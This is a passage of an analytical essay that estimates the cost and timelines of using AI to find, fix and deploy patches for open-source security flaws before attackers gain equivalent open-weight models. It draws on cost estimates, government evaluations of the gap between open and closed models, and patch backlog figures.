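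Suppose 90 flaws take 4 hours each and 10 take 100 hours each. A team that starts with the easy ones will fix 90% of the flaws with the first 26% of the work. Anyone who extrapolated from its early progress would expect it to finish in less than a third of the time it needs.

### A published estimate of the cost

Niplav's *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* gives a median estimate of $1.9 billion for fixing most vulnerabilities in open-source software. It puts a 5% chance on a cost below $31 million and a 5% chance on one above $168 billion. The mean is about $140 billion.

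An AI model wrote the first version of the calculation, and Niplav adjusted it. It mainly estimates the cost of running AI models, which companies charge for by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Niplav starts from the price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, but expects a model that can find and fix flaws to cost more.

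A separate calculation gives a sense of what these sums would buy:

- 270 billion lines of current public code (estimated earlier from the Software Heritage archive)
- 10 tokens per line (assumed)
- $10 per million tokens (assumed)

Reading all the code once would cost $27 million. Niplav's low estimate would cover about one reading, the median 70, and the high estimate more than 6,000. Nobody knows how many readings it takes to find most of the flaws, so a very wide range is reasonable.

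We should also expect a range this wide from multiplying several uncertain inputs. The high figure is about 5,400 times the low one. Four independent inputs would produce that spread if the high value of each were about 74 times its low value.

Multiplying uncertain inputs also explains why the mean is so far above the median. The product often has a roughly lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A cost ten times the median is then as likely as a cost of a tenth of the median, but the expensive outcome raises the average far more than the cheap one lowers it. For a lognormal distribution,

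mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread of the logarithm. Niplav's 5% and 95% figures imply a σ of about 2.6, which gives a mean of roughly $58 billion. The most expensive 5% of outcomes account for more than 80% of it. The published mean of $140 billion is higher still, so the model must give more weight to extreme costs than a lognormal distribution does.

The median is therefore a better guide to the likely bill. The mean would matter to someone who had promised to pay whatever the work cost, but a real funder can stop paying. With the lognormal distribution above and a spending limit of $10 billion, the funder would spend about $4 billion on average and have roughly a one in four chance of running out of money before the work was done.

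Measured costs from 2025 and 2026 fall within the range. Teams in DARPA's contest spent $6,600 per flaw. At that rate, finding and fixing the 11,000 to 270,000 severe flaws estimated for Debian would cost $73 million to $1.8 billion. The $1.4 billion that IFP proposed for open-source code is close to the median.

Niplav thinks the estimate is too low because it omits the cost of setting up the project, paying human supervisors and reviewers, and running tests. It also omits the search for complicated flaws that arise when programs interact. Some flaws, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, are partly in the hardware, and a software fix for them may slow the computer down or not exist.

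Getting users to install the patches could cost more than all of this. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* reports an IBM and Red Hat estimate for a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a tool that Java programs use to exchange data. If 285,000 applications had to deal with the flaw separately, the work would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million. Three such flaws would cost about $2.1 billion, which is more than Niplav's median estimate for patching nearly everything.

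IBM and Red Hat have launched a project to speed up such repairs, so they may benefit from a high estimate. Their assumption of 20 hours per application is also far too high for programs that update automatically. But even at 2 hours per application, fixing one flaw would cost $71 million.

### How much time is there?

One deadline is the date when attackers get AI as capable as the best models defenders have now. Companies can restrict who uses a closed model, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can monitor its users or withdraw it.

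The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

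Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models again took four to seven months to catch up, one would match it between August and November. At 3.2 patches a day, maintainers would fix only 390 to 680 flaws in that time, or 9% to 15% of the November backlog.

The gap could be longer this time. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. Even if the gap were three times AISI's upper figure, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview in January 2028.

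Each new closed model starts another such period, so defenders who always have the best model first could keep a lead of several months indefinitely. To benefit, they would have to find the newly discoverable flaws, fix them and install the patches before the next open-weight model arrived. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites the security company Tuskira's estimate that a fix reaches companies' machines three to five months after the flaw is privately reported. If fixes take five months and the open-weight model arrives after four, even a flaw reported on the first day is patched too late. Defenders would have four months to find and report flaws if fixes took three months and the open-weight model arrived after seven.

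Attackers might not need to find the flaws themselves. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects often reveal these clues before users have the fix, so the time available to fix a particular flaw can be much shorter than the gap between models.

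Waiting would make the work cheaper. On tasks that both models solved reliably, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while a comparable closed model from five months earlier cost $12.50. Since prices can fall 45-fold in five months, the cost of tokens is not a very firm lower bound on the cost of the project, though a commenter on Niplav's essay called it one. Niplav argues that defenders can't wait for such savings, because attackers would get the cheap models at the same time.

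The other deadline is the arrival of AI that is much more dangerous than today's. Forecasts range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if it were not deliberately delayed. The table shows when each job would end if it started in January 2027.

| Job | End date |
|---|---|
| Clear the 4,458 reported flaws at the current rate, with no new reports | Autumn 2030 |
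| Clear them at about eight times the current rate, with reports continuing | Start of 2029 |
| Translate 100 million lines with ten teams | Summer 2027 (merged) to summer 2032 (stable releases) |
| Disconnect the exposed industrial hosts with 200 people | Start of 2030 |
| Screen DNA orders under the American bill, if it passes that month | Mid-2028 to start of 2029 |

Most of these jobs could be finished by 2030, but few by the end of 2027. Because the deadline is uncertain, finishing sooner is valuable even when it doesn't guarantee success. For example, if there is a 20% chance of dangerous AI before 2029 and a 40% chance before 2031, finishing at the start of 2029 instead of the start of 2031 raises the chance of being in time from 60% to 80%.

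### What gets faster as AI improves

AI has already sped up finding flaws, writing patches and translating code, and better models will probably speed them up further. They could also help adapt fixes to older versions of a program. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that a project has added to its main code but not to a version that people use. Looking for these missing fixes used to be very hard but is now easy for both attackers and maintainers.

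The maintainers' patch rate has risen unevenly, from about 1.5 a day in the spring to 3 in the summer and 3.5 in the autumn. If AI helped them double their current rate of 3.2 every year while reports stayed at 21 a day, the backlog would grow for 2.7 years, peak at almost 16,000, and disappear 4.6 years from now. If the rate doubled every six months, the backlog would disappear in 2.4 years. Assuming that reports stay constant is optimistic, because the models that help maintainers write patches would also find more flaws.

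Installing patches is harder to speed up. According to Help Net Security, companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an ordinary software update, and longer for embedded devices or regulated systems. If a fix takes four months to reach a company's machines and four weeks of that is testing, making everything else ten times as fast would still leave a total of about 37 days. AI can run many of the tests, but a company that wants to test an update on the monthly payroll still has to wait for the end of the month.

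Too many patches could also slow installation. eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a flood of critical updates to all kinds of software at once. One study that Kumari cites found that organisations took 358 days to fix half of the flaws in software from outside suppliers. If they kept fixing half of what remained every 358 days, 12% of today's flaws would remain after three years.

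More intelligence will do little to speed up some steps. An engineer has to drive to a pumping station to replace a modem, at least until robots can do it. A legislature can use AI to draft a screening law in an afternoon, but it still has to hold a vote, and companies then need time to comply.
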